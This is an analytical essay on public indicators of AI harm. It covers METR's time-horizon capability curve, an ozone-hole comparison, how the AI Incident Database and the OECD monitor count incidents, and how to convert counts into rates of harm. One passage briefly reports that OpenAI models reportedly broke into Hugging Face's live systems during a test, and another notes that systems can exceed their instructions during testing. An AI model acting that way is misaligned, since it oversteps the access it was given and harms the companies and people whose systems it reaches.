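# Public indicators of AI harm and risk to set beside AI capability curves

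## What a harm-facing indicator must do that a capability curve does not

A capability curve charts what AI systems can do over time. Researchers give each new model the same kind of test, plot the result against the model's release date, and fit a line through the points. The best-known lines have climbed steeply and are now a common way to show a general audience how fast the technology is moving. They do not show how much damage AI systems are doing or how close anyone is to serious danger. A harm-facing indicator is a public signal meant to show such damage or danger, and no single one has won general acceptance.

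At least five public indicators are candidates. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and publish running totals. Developers and government institutes publish results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some developers also define risk levels and announce when a model reaches a higher one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe, and now includes AI among its reasons for the setting.

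### METR's time horizon

Probably the most widely cited capability curve comes from METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure it plots, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human typically needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

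METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current chart, sets out the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do most of them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Then it runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

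p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in the brackets is 1 and p is one half.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released revised horizons, giving 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Two months later METR (2026) reported fixing a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. In October 2026 Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that uses METR's data file, gave 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had added no new value to its chart since 8 May, when it also warned that measurements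 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

People misread the time horizon so often that one of its main developers wrote a list of corrections (METR, 2026). The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. It also varies with the kind of work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks. Even within software, the 50% success rate averages over tasks with very different results. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

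A rise in the time horizon does not by itself show a rise in harm. Most of the tasks are harmless, and in the exceptions, such as some cybersecurity tasks, the skill of finding a flaw in a program can be used to repair it as well as to break in. The horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate. METR points out that some work is worth delegating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But a fraudster who loses nothing when an attempt fails may be satisfied with one success in fifty. The same horizon can therefore overstate a model's usefulness to an employer and understate its usefulness to a criminal, and the curve does not distinguish between the two.

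### The steps between capability and harm

Whether a model's ability leads to harm depends on access, use and safeguards. For example, the developer of a model that can find exploitable flaws in software may keep it in-house, sell it to vetted customers, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. That choice determines who has access. Someone then has to misuse the model, or use it for an ordinary task in which it goes wrong. Safeguards can still prevent the damage. The model may refuse, the developer may detect the account and close it, or the targeted hospital may have already repaired the flaw.

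These steps combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. If a developer doubles a model's skill but cuts the number of people who can use it to a hundredth, harm may well fall. Harm can also rise while the capability curve stays flat, because last year's model has become cheaper or somebody has found a way round its refusals. Some harm doesn't involve every step. A system that exceeds its instructions during its developer's own testing can do damage before any customer uses it, so "access" has to include what the system can reach as well as who can use it.

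METR assesses capability and risk separately. Its November 2025 progress report (METR, 2025) describes a risk assessment programme that grew out of its earlier model evaluations. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that month, METR carried out both an evaluation and a risk assessment. The risk assessment would have been redundant if the time horizon were enough to establish the risk.

The five candidates measure different points along this route, which largely determines whether they lead or lag. A leading indicator moves before harm occurs, and a lagging one moves afterwards. Incident counts lag, apart from any warning that the near misses in them provide. Dangerous-capability evaluations lead. Like the time horizon, they measure models, but on tasks that the testers chose because success would be alarming. A developer's declaration that a model has reached a higher risk level also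 leads, but it comes slightly later, when someone turns test results into a decision about access and safeguards. The AI Safety Index grades companies' precautions, and it leads only if better grades mean less harm later, which needs to be shown. The Doomsday Clock has no fixed place on the route because a board of experts weighs everything at once, including nuclear weapons and climate change, and gives one forward-looking verdict.

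Leading and lagging indicators both have weaknesses, so neither is preferable outright. A leading indicator leaves time to act, but it is only as reliable as the theory that connects it to harm, and for AI those theories are still at an early stage. A lagging indicator needs much less theory, but for the dangers that worry people most, a count of catastrophes stays at zero until the first one happens.

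### Measurability, credibility and salience

Wherever an indicator takes its reading, three properties decide whether it could do for harm what the time horizon has done for capability.

An indicator is measurable if a written rule defines what counts and a second team, working from the rule alone, would arrive at the same figure. When the producer changes the rule, it must also recalculate the old readings, so that a rise on the chart reflects a rise in the thing measured.

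The time horizon itself only partly meets these requirements. METR defines it clearly and publishes its analysis code and data. But when METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that it expects to take a human eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

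The capability curve is still informative despite these measurement errors because the time horizon has grown so much. It lengthened about ninetyfold between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Opus 4.5, so an error of a factor of two hardly changes the trend. METR defends the curve in much the same way, treating the slope over several orders of magnitude as the result rather than the value for any one model. A harm-facing indicator will seldom show this much growth. If a count of harms rises by a third in a year, an instrument that can be wrong by a factor of two cannot show whether harm really increased. Unless harm starts doubling every few months, it therefore has to be measured more precisely than capability.

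An indicator is credible if people with different interests have reason to trust the reading and whoever produces it. That depends on whether the producer gains from a high or low reading, whether outsiders can inspect the raw material, and whether the people with the most to lose from a bad reading would accept it anyway. A developer that announces the danger level of its own model has a commercial stake in the answer, and a campaigning organisation may have a stake in the opposite answer. Candour about error helps, and METR's researchers have been unusually candid. One of them, who wrote the list of corrections, admits to having no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

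Salience is how readily people who do not follow the subject notice, understand and remember a signal. A signal is more salient if they can see at once which direction is bad, if it bears on something that could happen to them, and if it keeps returning to the news. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, an easy unit to grasp, which must account for some of its fame. But it is not obvious whether a rise in the time horizon is good or bad. At least one large venture-capital firm has cited METR's chart as grounds for investing more in AI, and it is hard to imagine a chart of injuries being used that way.

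### The ozone hole

The Antarctic ozone hole is a useful comparison because it did well on all three counts, and historians and sociologists have studied how.

Ozone, a form of oxygen, absorbs the most harmful ultraviolet light in a layer between about 10 and 35 kilometres above the ground. Where the layer thins, people below run a greater risk of sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1980s scientists found that the layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every southern spring. This seasonal thinning is called the ozone hole, though there is no actual hole, as the encyclopedia entry *Ozone Hole* explains. Chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that industry used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, caused the thinning.

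Scientists measure the thinning in Dobson units. One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at the Earth's surface at 0°C. A typical reading over most of the planet is about 300 units, or three millimetres. By convention, the hole is the area with less than 220 units, a level that readings over Antarctica had not fallen below before 1979. NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, put the springtime minimum since the early 1990s at about 100 units. With this unit and threshold, anyone with the right instrument can determine whether there is a hole this year and how large it is. The hole also opens and closes every year, so scientists can test the previous year's reading against a new one, and newspapers have a new occasion to report it.

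A small team at the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017). The team used the Dobson spectrophotometer, whose design had hardly changed since the 1920s. They calibrated it regularly and kept to one method, so they never had to splice together data from different instruments. Grevsmühl contrasts this with Michael Mann's "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. Thermometer records go back only to the mid-nineteenth century, so Mann had to reconstruct earlier temperatures from indirect evidence, and his harshest critics focused on the uncertainty of that data.

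Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the Halley Bay results in a four-page paper in *Nature* in May 1985. They designed the graphs carefully. One placed October averages, which plunged, above February averages, which did not. Another drew the highest and lowest values from 1957 to 1973 as an envelope, to show that recent October values fell well outside it. The published version had a narrower year axis than Shanklin's early draft, which made the fall look steeper. Farman thought the point would be obvious even to a lay reader. Scientists reacted promptly, but according to Grevsmühl, few news outlets noticed the work and even fewer noticed the graphs. He attributes this at least partly to the graphs' form, because they showed data from only one research station.

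NASA's satellite maps brought the ozone loss to a wide audience. An instrument on the Nimbus 7 satellite took about 140,000 measurements a day, and NASA's scientists combined them into a single picture of the southern hemisphere. They joined points of equal ozone with contour lines, which gave the thin region an edge, and assigned false colours to the concentrations. On the first map NASA published, for 1 October 1983, yellow and red marked the severe loss; more recent maps use blue and purple. The scientists chose the colours and, in a sense, the edge, but the underlying numbers were measurements. In late 1985 a newspaper story, with a simplified contour map and a black patch over Antarctica, brought the words "ozone hole" to a large public. Animations then showed the hole widening and closing over successive years.

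The sociologist Sheldon Ungar has asked why the public took in the ozone threat but so little about climate change, which scientists had also warned about. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, Ungar (2000) assumes that most people know very little science and have good reasons not to learn more. He argues that the ozone threat reached them anyway because it fitted what he calls bridging metaphors, ready-made images from popular culture that let people understand a new thing through an old one. Anyone who had seen a science-fiction film could picture a shield with a hole in it and deadly rays coming through, without knowing any chemistry. Ozone loss also produced a "hot crisis", his term for a sense of immediate and concrete risk with some bearing on everyday life. On his account, climate change had neither advantage. Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who studied the hole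 in its early years, also points to the link with everyday life in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, saying that people understood that damage to the ozone layer would mean more skin cancer.

Attention of this sort does not last on its own. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that the public paid little notice to scientists' claims about warming until the drought of summer 1988 frightened people, and that receptiveness faded along with concern about the drought. An indicator that depends on one dramatic event loses attention when the event does. The ozone hole may have avoided this because it returned every year, though Ungar's argument does not establish that.

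It is harder to say whether the images changed policy. On 16 September 1987 the main CFC-producing and CFC-consuming countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these gases. Scientists did not then agree on the mechanism behind the Antarctic losses, and negotiators said they had deliberately disregarded the hole for that reason. *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023) argues that the pictures still "loomed large" for many of the people involved and played a significant part in the outcome. Much of its evidence is that the pictures appeared in the press, on television, and at expert and diplomatic meetings. This makes it very likely that the negotiators saw the pictures, but somewhat less certain that the pictures swayed them. The New Republic stresses another explanation, that DuPont, a leading CFC maker, had substitutes close at hand.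 Grevsmühl and Briday reply in effect that research on substitutes was not far advanced in the mid-1980s, and that the biggest US companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months of negotiation. The negotiators' denials deserve some weight, but they had strong reasons to say that they had acted on settled science rather than on alarming images.

The maps were also not quite right. Grevsmühl and Briday note that a panel formed in 1986 to reconcile the satellite data with the ground-based Dobson network concluded that the satellite instrument overstated the depletion. The panel reached this conclusion months after the treaty talks had ended, and could do so only because the Dobson network provided an independent, if less vivid, check on the satellite data. The public also misunderstood the ozone hole in a different way, and nobody has fully corrected the misunderstanding. *Is there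 a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight in ten Spaniards believe the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change. Science has never supported this belief, which suggests that people can remember an image well and still connect it to the wrong problem.

In the 1985 graph, Farman's team plotted falling ozone values beside rising CFC concentrations, with the CFC scale inverted so that the two sets of points ran together. Proposals to put a harm-facing indicator beside an AI capability curve likewise pair a suspected cause with the damage. Grevsmühl observes that the ozone pairing was reasonable but speculative when published, since correlation does not prove causation and the role of polar clouds in the chemistry only emerged from 1986 onwards. The team guessed right, but anyone who draws the equivalent chart for AI will be making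 a similar guess about a longer and less well understood series of steps between cause and harm.

The thickness of the ozone over Halley Bay in October 1984 did not depend on who measured it or what they hoped to find, and it gave warning of most of the skin cancers that the ozone hole threatened to cause. None of the five AI indicators is quite this kind of measurement. The Doomsday Clock is a judgement, the AI Safety Index is a set of grades, and a risk-level declaration is a company's decision about its own product. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure a model under test conditions, many steps before any injury. Incident counts start from things that happened, but the databases count only the events that somebody noticed, reported and classified as AI incidents, so the total can grow without any change in the number of events.

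## Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, and anyone can search it, download it or send in a report. By the end of July 2026, its editors had reached incident number 1,618. Stanford University takes its yearly totals of AI incidents from this database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other large count. Its software scans the news in many languages and selects the events to count with little human help.

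### From a news report to an incident number

On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly failed to detect the glass of a Chicago bus shelter and crashed into it. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, reportedly also hit a Chicago bus shelter. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list of new entries, records them as Incidents 1567 and 1568. They are simple enough to show how the procedure works.

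First, somebody has to write about the crash in public, because the editors work mainly from news reports, legal allegations and other open sources. A reader can then submit the article through the website, or an editor can find it while searching.

An editor then applies the inclusion rule. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) defines an incident as any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The crash qualifies because the robot was steering itself and damaged a bus shelter. Near misses can qualify too, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8). Editors classify a danger that has not yet led to an event, such as a known weakness in detecting glass, as an "issue" rather than an incident.

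Next, the editor checks whether the event already has an incident number. Most events attract several reports. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, about four for each. The database's guide for editors warns against treating a later article, lawsuit, correction or response as a new event. Editors could also mistake separate events for duplicates. Two reports describe a delivery robot hitting a Chicago bus shelter in the same week, but the companies and dates differ.

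Finally, the editor writes a cautious title, names the companies involved and records the date of the event, not of the entry. That date can be hard to establish. In an interview published by the AI Incident Database, one editor said that finding the first date of harm is time-consuming, and mentioned articles that cover several harms at once. The two robots crashed in March, and the editors added them sometime between May and July. A crash from the previous December, added on the same day, would have counted toward the 2025 total instead.

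Some of the dates are rough. Incident 1509, about a man in Somerset who lost £140,000 to a cryptocurrency scam, and Incident 1617, about dashcams that allegedly collected truckers' biometric data, are both dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder for "some time in 2020". Incident 1419 concerns fake images that circulated during Ireland's 2024 general election campaign, but it is recorded in the wrong year, with a date of 16 February 2025. That may be when a news outlet reported the story.

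### Hard cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an example used by Paeth and colleagues, has no obvious time or place, unlike a robot hitting a pane of glass. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. The accusations left families in severe financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Outsiders cannot say exactly when the algorithm became part of the process or when the harm ended, and it is unclear whether this was one incident or one for every family. The database counts the whole scandal as one incident, Incident 101, and the two bus shelter collisions as two.

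Mass-market products raise a similar problem. A chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of them in nearly the same way, even if it fails only rarely. The editors class an event as a "variant" if it involves the same cause and system as an incident already on file, and a similar harm. This suits the database's stated purpose of making similar incidents less likely to happen again, because one good description of a fault is enough for that. It works much less well for counting, since a fault that goes on to hurt a thousand more people may add nothing to the total.

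In practice, the editors combine related events only some of the time. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes Quantum AI, an investment fraud that has run in many countries since about 2020 and is reportedly promoted with faked media. He was working to make Incident 1236 the central entry for it. But the editors later gave separate numbers (1260, 1388 and 1549) to faked endorsements of Quantum AI that used the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, the Indian author Sudha Murty and the Irish prime minister Micheál Martin. The fraud could reasonably count as one incident or many, and an outsider could not tell from the inclusion rule which the editors would choose.

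The definition also sets no minimum level of harm, and editors have to judge whether AI played a large enough part in an event. Incident 1376 involved a delivery van that got stuck on tidal mudflats in Essex because its satellite navigation directed it there. In Incident 1470, an AI agent completed a small programming task that a project had set aside for a newcomer to learn on. Another careful editor might have rejected both. Editors also have to make judgements about political satire. Atherton (2026), in the *AI Incident Roundup* for November to January, says the database generally excludes it, but he included an arrest photograph that the White House had allegedly altered.

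Other cases are hard because nobody can establish the facts. Paeth and colleagues point out that an AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and often there is no way to find out. This is why almost every incident title contains "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". For some entries, it is also unclear who was hurt. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations allegedly pushed claims of election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. The editors include such harms to society but admit that these are perhaps the hardest to compare with anything else.

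People applying a written rule that needs so much interpretation may reach different results. The best available evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose annotators have classified the harm in 214 of the incidents. CSET refined its definitions, examples and questions over several rounds, and Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the disagreement between annotators without eliminating it. Those annotators classified only events already in the database. A more useful test would be whether two editors given the same news would admit the same events, but the paper reports no such test. The rule also changes, so editors in 2021 and 2026 were not applying quite the same one. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls its criteria adaptive and says that editors accept or reject reports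 under "a growing rule set".

### The OECD's automated count

The OECD automates most of this judgement. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The OECD retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD defines an incident as having led to actual harm and a hazard as something that could plausibly do so. It would ordinarily class a near miss as a hazard, whereas the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident.

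The models then label each article in the group the same way, and the event gets the most common label. If the summary of an event suggests an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. Finally, the software searches for duplicates. It represents each summary as a list of numbers, finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with it.

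Unlike a handful of editors, the software can work in many languages without getting tired, and it applies the same prompts to all the news that Event Registry covers. But it makes mistakes that an editor would probably catch. It collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. On 14 September 2026 the OECD's public page, *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, listed as an incident Iowa's plan for distributing money from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, that would be a response to an old harm. On 12 September the page listed two separate hazards for what was plainly the same news, a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development. A third hazard that day was a letter from 25 Fields Medal winners about the future of mathematics.

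The totals can also change without explanation. The OECD's page listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 when its newest entry was from 16 September. The total fell by nearly 600, perhaps because someone merged duplicates or reclassified old events. The description of the method is also inconsistent, giving the daily number of incidents and hazards as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

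The OECD introduced this procedure in November 2024 to replace older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling earlier events with the new method, which is the right way to handle the change. Until that work is complete, some of any rise in the count from before November 2024 to after it may come from the change in method.

### The annual totals

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. For the OECD monitor, excluding hazards, the report gives a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. The OECD's software therefore found more incidents in that month than the AI Incident Database's human editors found in all of 2025. Stanford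 HAI concludes that both sources show a consistent and sharp increase.

The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend mainly on the news and will rise if journalists write more about AI. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its page's subtitle, "automated media discourse monitor", and the title of its study, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, describe the data more accurately than "AI incidents" does.

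The one cross-check that does not rely on newspaper reports is a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, which asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In each year, 8% said yes. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This is some evidence that incidents are really increasing, but mainly in organisations that were already having them. The survey had no respondents from China, and it does not cover most of the incidents in the database, such as scams against private individuals.

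The totals for past years keep changing because editors file each incident under the year it happened, even if they add it later. Stanford's chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so every incident from those eight years was added retrospectively. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, warns that the figures may change and are probably too low, especially for regions with less media coverage.

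The revisions can be large. From May through July 2026, after Stanford HAI published its report in April, the editors added 41 incidents dated 2025 and only four dated 2024. Unless they also deleted or redated some incidents, the 2025 total is now at least 403, 11% more than the published figure. The latest year has always had the least time for incidents to be added, which by itself makes recent growth look smaller than it was, but editors who search harder each year make growth look larger. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is unclear whether the 55% is too high or too low.

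### The rise of summer 2026

The quarterly roundups show how this affects short-term trends. The editors added 101 incident numbers between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 between February and April 2026, and 148 between May and July. A chart of these counts would show three nearly flat quarters followed by a 36% jump, which readers could easily take as a sign that AI harm rose sharply that summer.

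Atherton's interest in Kosovo explains part of the rise. He had seen reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the country's election in June, so he looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. Fifteen of the 148 titles concern Kosovo, and six of those events date from 2025. Without the fifteen, the quarter's total is 133 and the rise is 22%. Atherton warns that clusters like this one "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". He mentions two other clusters in the same batch, one of self-driving vehicle incidents and one of chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier.

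The quarter before had a similar cluster, which the 22% figure does not account for. Atherton (2026) reports in the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April that he had been running concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sources in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans. Twelve of that quarter's 109 titles concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria. Removing those as well gives a rise of 37%, slightly more than the uncorrected figure. Alternatively, counting only events that took place in the same quarter in which the editors added them, regardless of location, gives a rise of 24%.

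| Entries included | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new incident numbers | 109 | 148 | 36% |
| All except Kosovo in the later quarter | 109 | 133 | 22% |
| All except Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria in both quarters | 97 | 133 | 37% |
| Only events that happened in the quarter itself | 45 | 56 | 24% |

The last row is probably the fairest of the four, but it still includes eight of the Kosovo incidents and leaves out most of the data. Only 56 of the 148 incidents happened between May and July. Of the rest, 35 happened earlier in 2026, 53 happened between 2020 and 2025, and four have no date.

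The Kosovo search made the database a better archive. Stanford HAI notes that the database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents, and the way to fix that is to read the press in other languages. But each time an editor fills a gap like this, the total rises for a reason unrelated to the amount of harm. The team that measured ozone at Halley Bay used one instrument and one method for nearly thirty years. The equivalent here would be a fixed list of news sources, searched in the same way every quarter, with the results published separately from the main archive.

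The next roundup, for August to October, should appear in November. Incident numbers appear to have reached 1783 already, judging by the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page. That would be 165 new numbers since the end of July, so another jump is likely. Incident 1783 itself happened in April.

### How far to trust the raw count

The total number of incidents does poorly on measurability, although the list itself does well. The written rule for what counts as an incident keeps growing and doesn't define a single event. The total also depends on how hard people look for incidents. Editors' choices alone could change it by a third from one quarter to the next. A rise from under 100 incidents a year to 362 is harder to dismiss as a result of how incidents are counted, although growth in AI news must account for some of it.

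An advantage of the count is that anyone can check it entry by entry. Each entry is a numbered public claim about a particular event, with at least one source and nearly always a date. Every recount above needed only the titles and dates that the editors publish. A critic who thinks that a van on a mudflat is not an AI incident can remove it and publish a lower figure. Like other lagging indicators, the count also requires little theory, because most of the harm it records has already happened, at least allegedly.

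This openness also makes the count more credible, as does the editor's willingness to explain why he doesn't trust his own trend. The database's funding is a weaker point. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* described incident databases as dependent on reports from the public, volunteer data entry, and inconsistent donations. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) writes that the database has always run on a tight budget and that its hosting costs have begun to rise. He wants sponsorship from the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps companies manage legal and operational risks. Sponsors would get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database".

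The sponsors sell protection against AI incidents, so a rising count helps their business. There is no sign that a sponsor has ever influenced an entry, but an AI company that disliked the figures would surely point out this conflict of interest. A more ordinary danger is a loss of funding, which would lead the editors to add fewer incidents and make the count fall even though the harm continued.

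The OECD monitor has sturdier backing, from an intergovernmental body and a charitable foundation. It uses OpenAI's models to classify whether news describes an incident, including news about OpenAI itself, though nobody has shown that this affects the results. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles, and asks people not to report the monitor's contents as the official views of the organisation or its members.

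The count has some of the features that make a public signal salient. Everyone can see that more incidents are worse, and Stanford's report gives newspapers a new figure each spring. Individual cases are easy to remember. In one, scammers reportedly sent a Florida couple an AI-generated image of their missing puppy and asked them to pay the vet's bill. The total is much harder to picture, because an "incident" has no standard size. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reportedly broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. This counts as one incident (Incident 1604), the same as each of the two bus shelter incidents. The total also comes without any measure of how much people were using AI, so readers can't tell whether 362 incidents in 2025 is a lot.

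## From incident counts to rates of harm

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. To find out whether AI became more dangerous to use, someone has to separate that rise into the things that could have produced it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three: how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Reporting has two stages here, the press and then the database, so the recorded count is a product of four factors:

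C = E × r × p × d

C is the number of incidents in the database for a given year. E is exposure, the amount of AI use that could have led to harm, and r is the number of harmful events per unit of use. The press reports a share p of those events, and the editors enter a share d of what the press reports. Most readers want to know r or the total number of harmful events, E × r, but the database shows only C.

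The growth in C from one year to the next is the product of the growth in each of its four factors. From 2024 to 2025, C grew from 233 to 362, so that product is 1.55. Assuming the press and the editors caught the same share of events in both years, the rate of harm was flat if use grew by 55%, fell by 22% if use doubled, and rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%.

### Dividing by the number of users

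ChatGPT's weekly users are the most convenient measure of use. Mengesha and colleagues put them at 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Averaging the figures at either end of each year gives roughly 220 million users for 2024 and 575 million for 2025, so use grew by a factor of 2.6. Every row of this table is consistent with the same 55% rise in recorded incidents:

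| Growth in use | Share of harmful events recorded (p × d) | Harmful events per unit of use (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | Doubled | Down 70% |
| 2.6 times | Unchanged | Down 41% |
| 2.6 times | Down 41% | Unchanged |
| 2.6 times | Halved | Up 19% |
| 1.2 times | Unchanged | Up 29% |

Including the incidents that editors added after Stanford published its totals shrinks the fall in the second row only a little, from 41% to about 35%.

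Nobody has measured p or d, and either could have changed a lot, so the second row can't be taken as the answer. More reporters now cover AI, which would raise p. Atherton attributes part of the rise in incidents to this, as Booth reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). But reporters are less likely to cover a kind of harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice, once it becomes common, which would lower p.

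The number of ChatGPT users is also a poor measure of E. Someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all day. The number also leaves out other chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so chatbot use as a whole grew faster than ChatGPT's. And most recorded incidents have little to do with ChatGPT. According to MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the database's entries by type, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice may never have used a chatbot.

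The OECD has also remarked that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although at a conference in January the OECD (2026) had described that share as stable. The denominator here is news coverage, which includes product launches, share prices and speeches by ministers, so a busy year for AI investment could lower the share even if chatbots had become more harmful. The share partly adjusts for growing press interest in AI but not for growing use of AI, and a fall in it cannot show that AI is getting safer.

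### One kind of harm at a time

A denominator has to match the harm, so the first step is to choose one harm. Mengesha and colleagues write each question to a template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count, and over what period. Their worked example concerns US users who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of those conversations per year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

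No company or agency publishes that number, so they built it up in three steps.

1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's user figures, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American. The estimate rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%. In October 2025 OpenAI had reported that this share of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Over a full year, that comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
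3. They multiplied by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's own standard. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October. The result is about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

So exposure tripled, harm grew by a factor of 1.7, and harm per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. The raw incident counts did not show this fall. A search of the AI Incident Database for the same harm found 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

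The estimate also has weaknesses. OpenAI measured the share of bad replies on conversations it describes as challenging, which are presumably harder than most, but Mengesha and colleagues apply that share to every such conversation and to every company's chatbots. They also apply the 0.15% to both years, so estimated exposure changes only with the number of users, and all of the estimated improvement comes from OpenAI's account of its own models. They rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Harm per conversation fell while exposure grew in 59% of runs, both grew in 10%, and the trend was too weak to classify in 32%.

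Yearly totals can also hide a turning point, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% in January 2024 to 8% in December 2025, while the number of conversations grew sevenfold. On the paper's assumptions, the monthly number of harmful conversations rose until July 2025 and then fell back to about its starting level by December, but the annual figures show only a rise.

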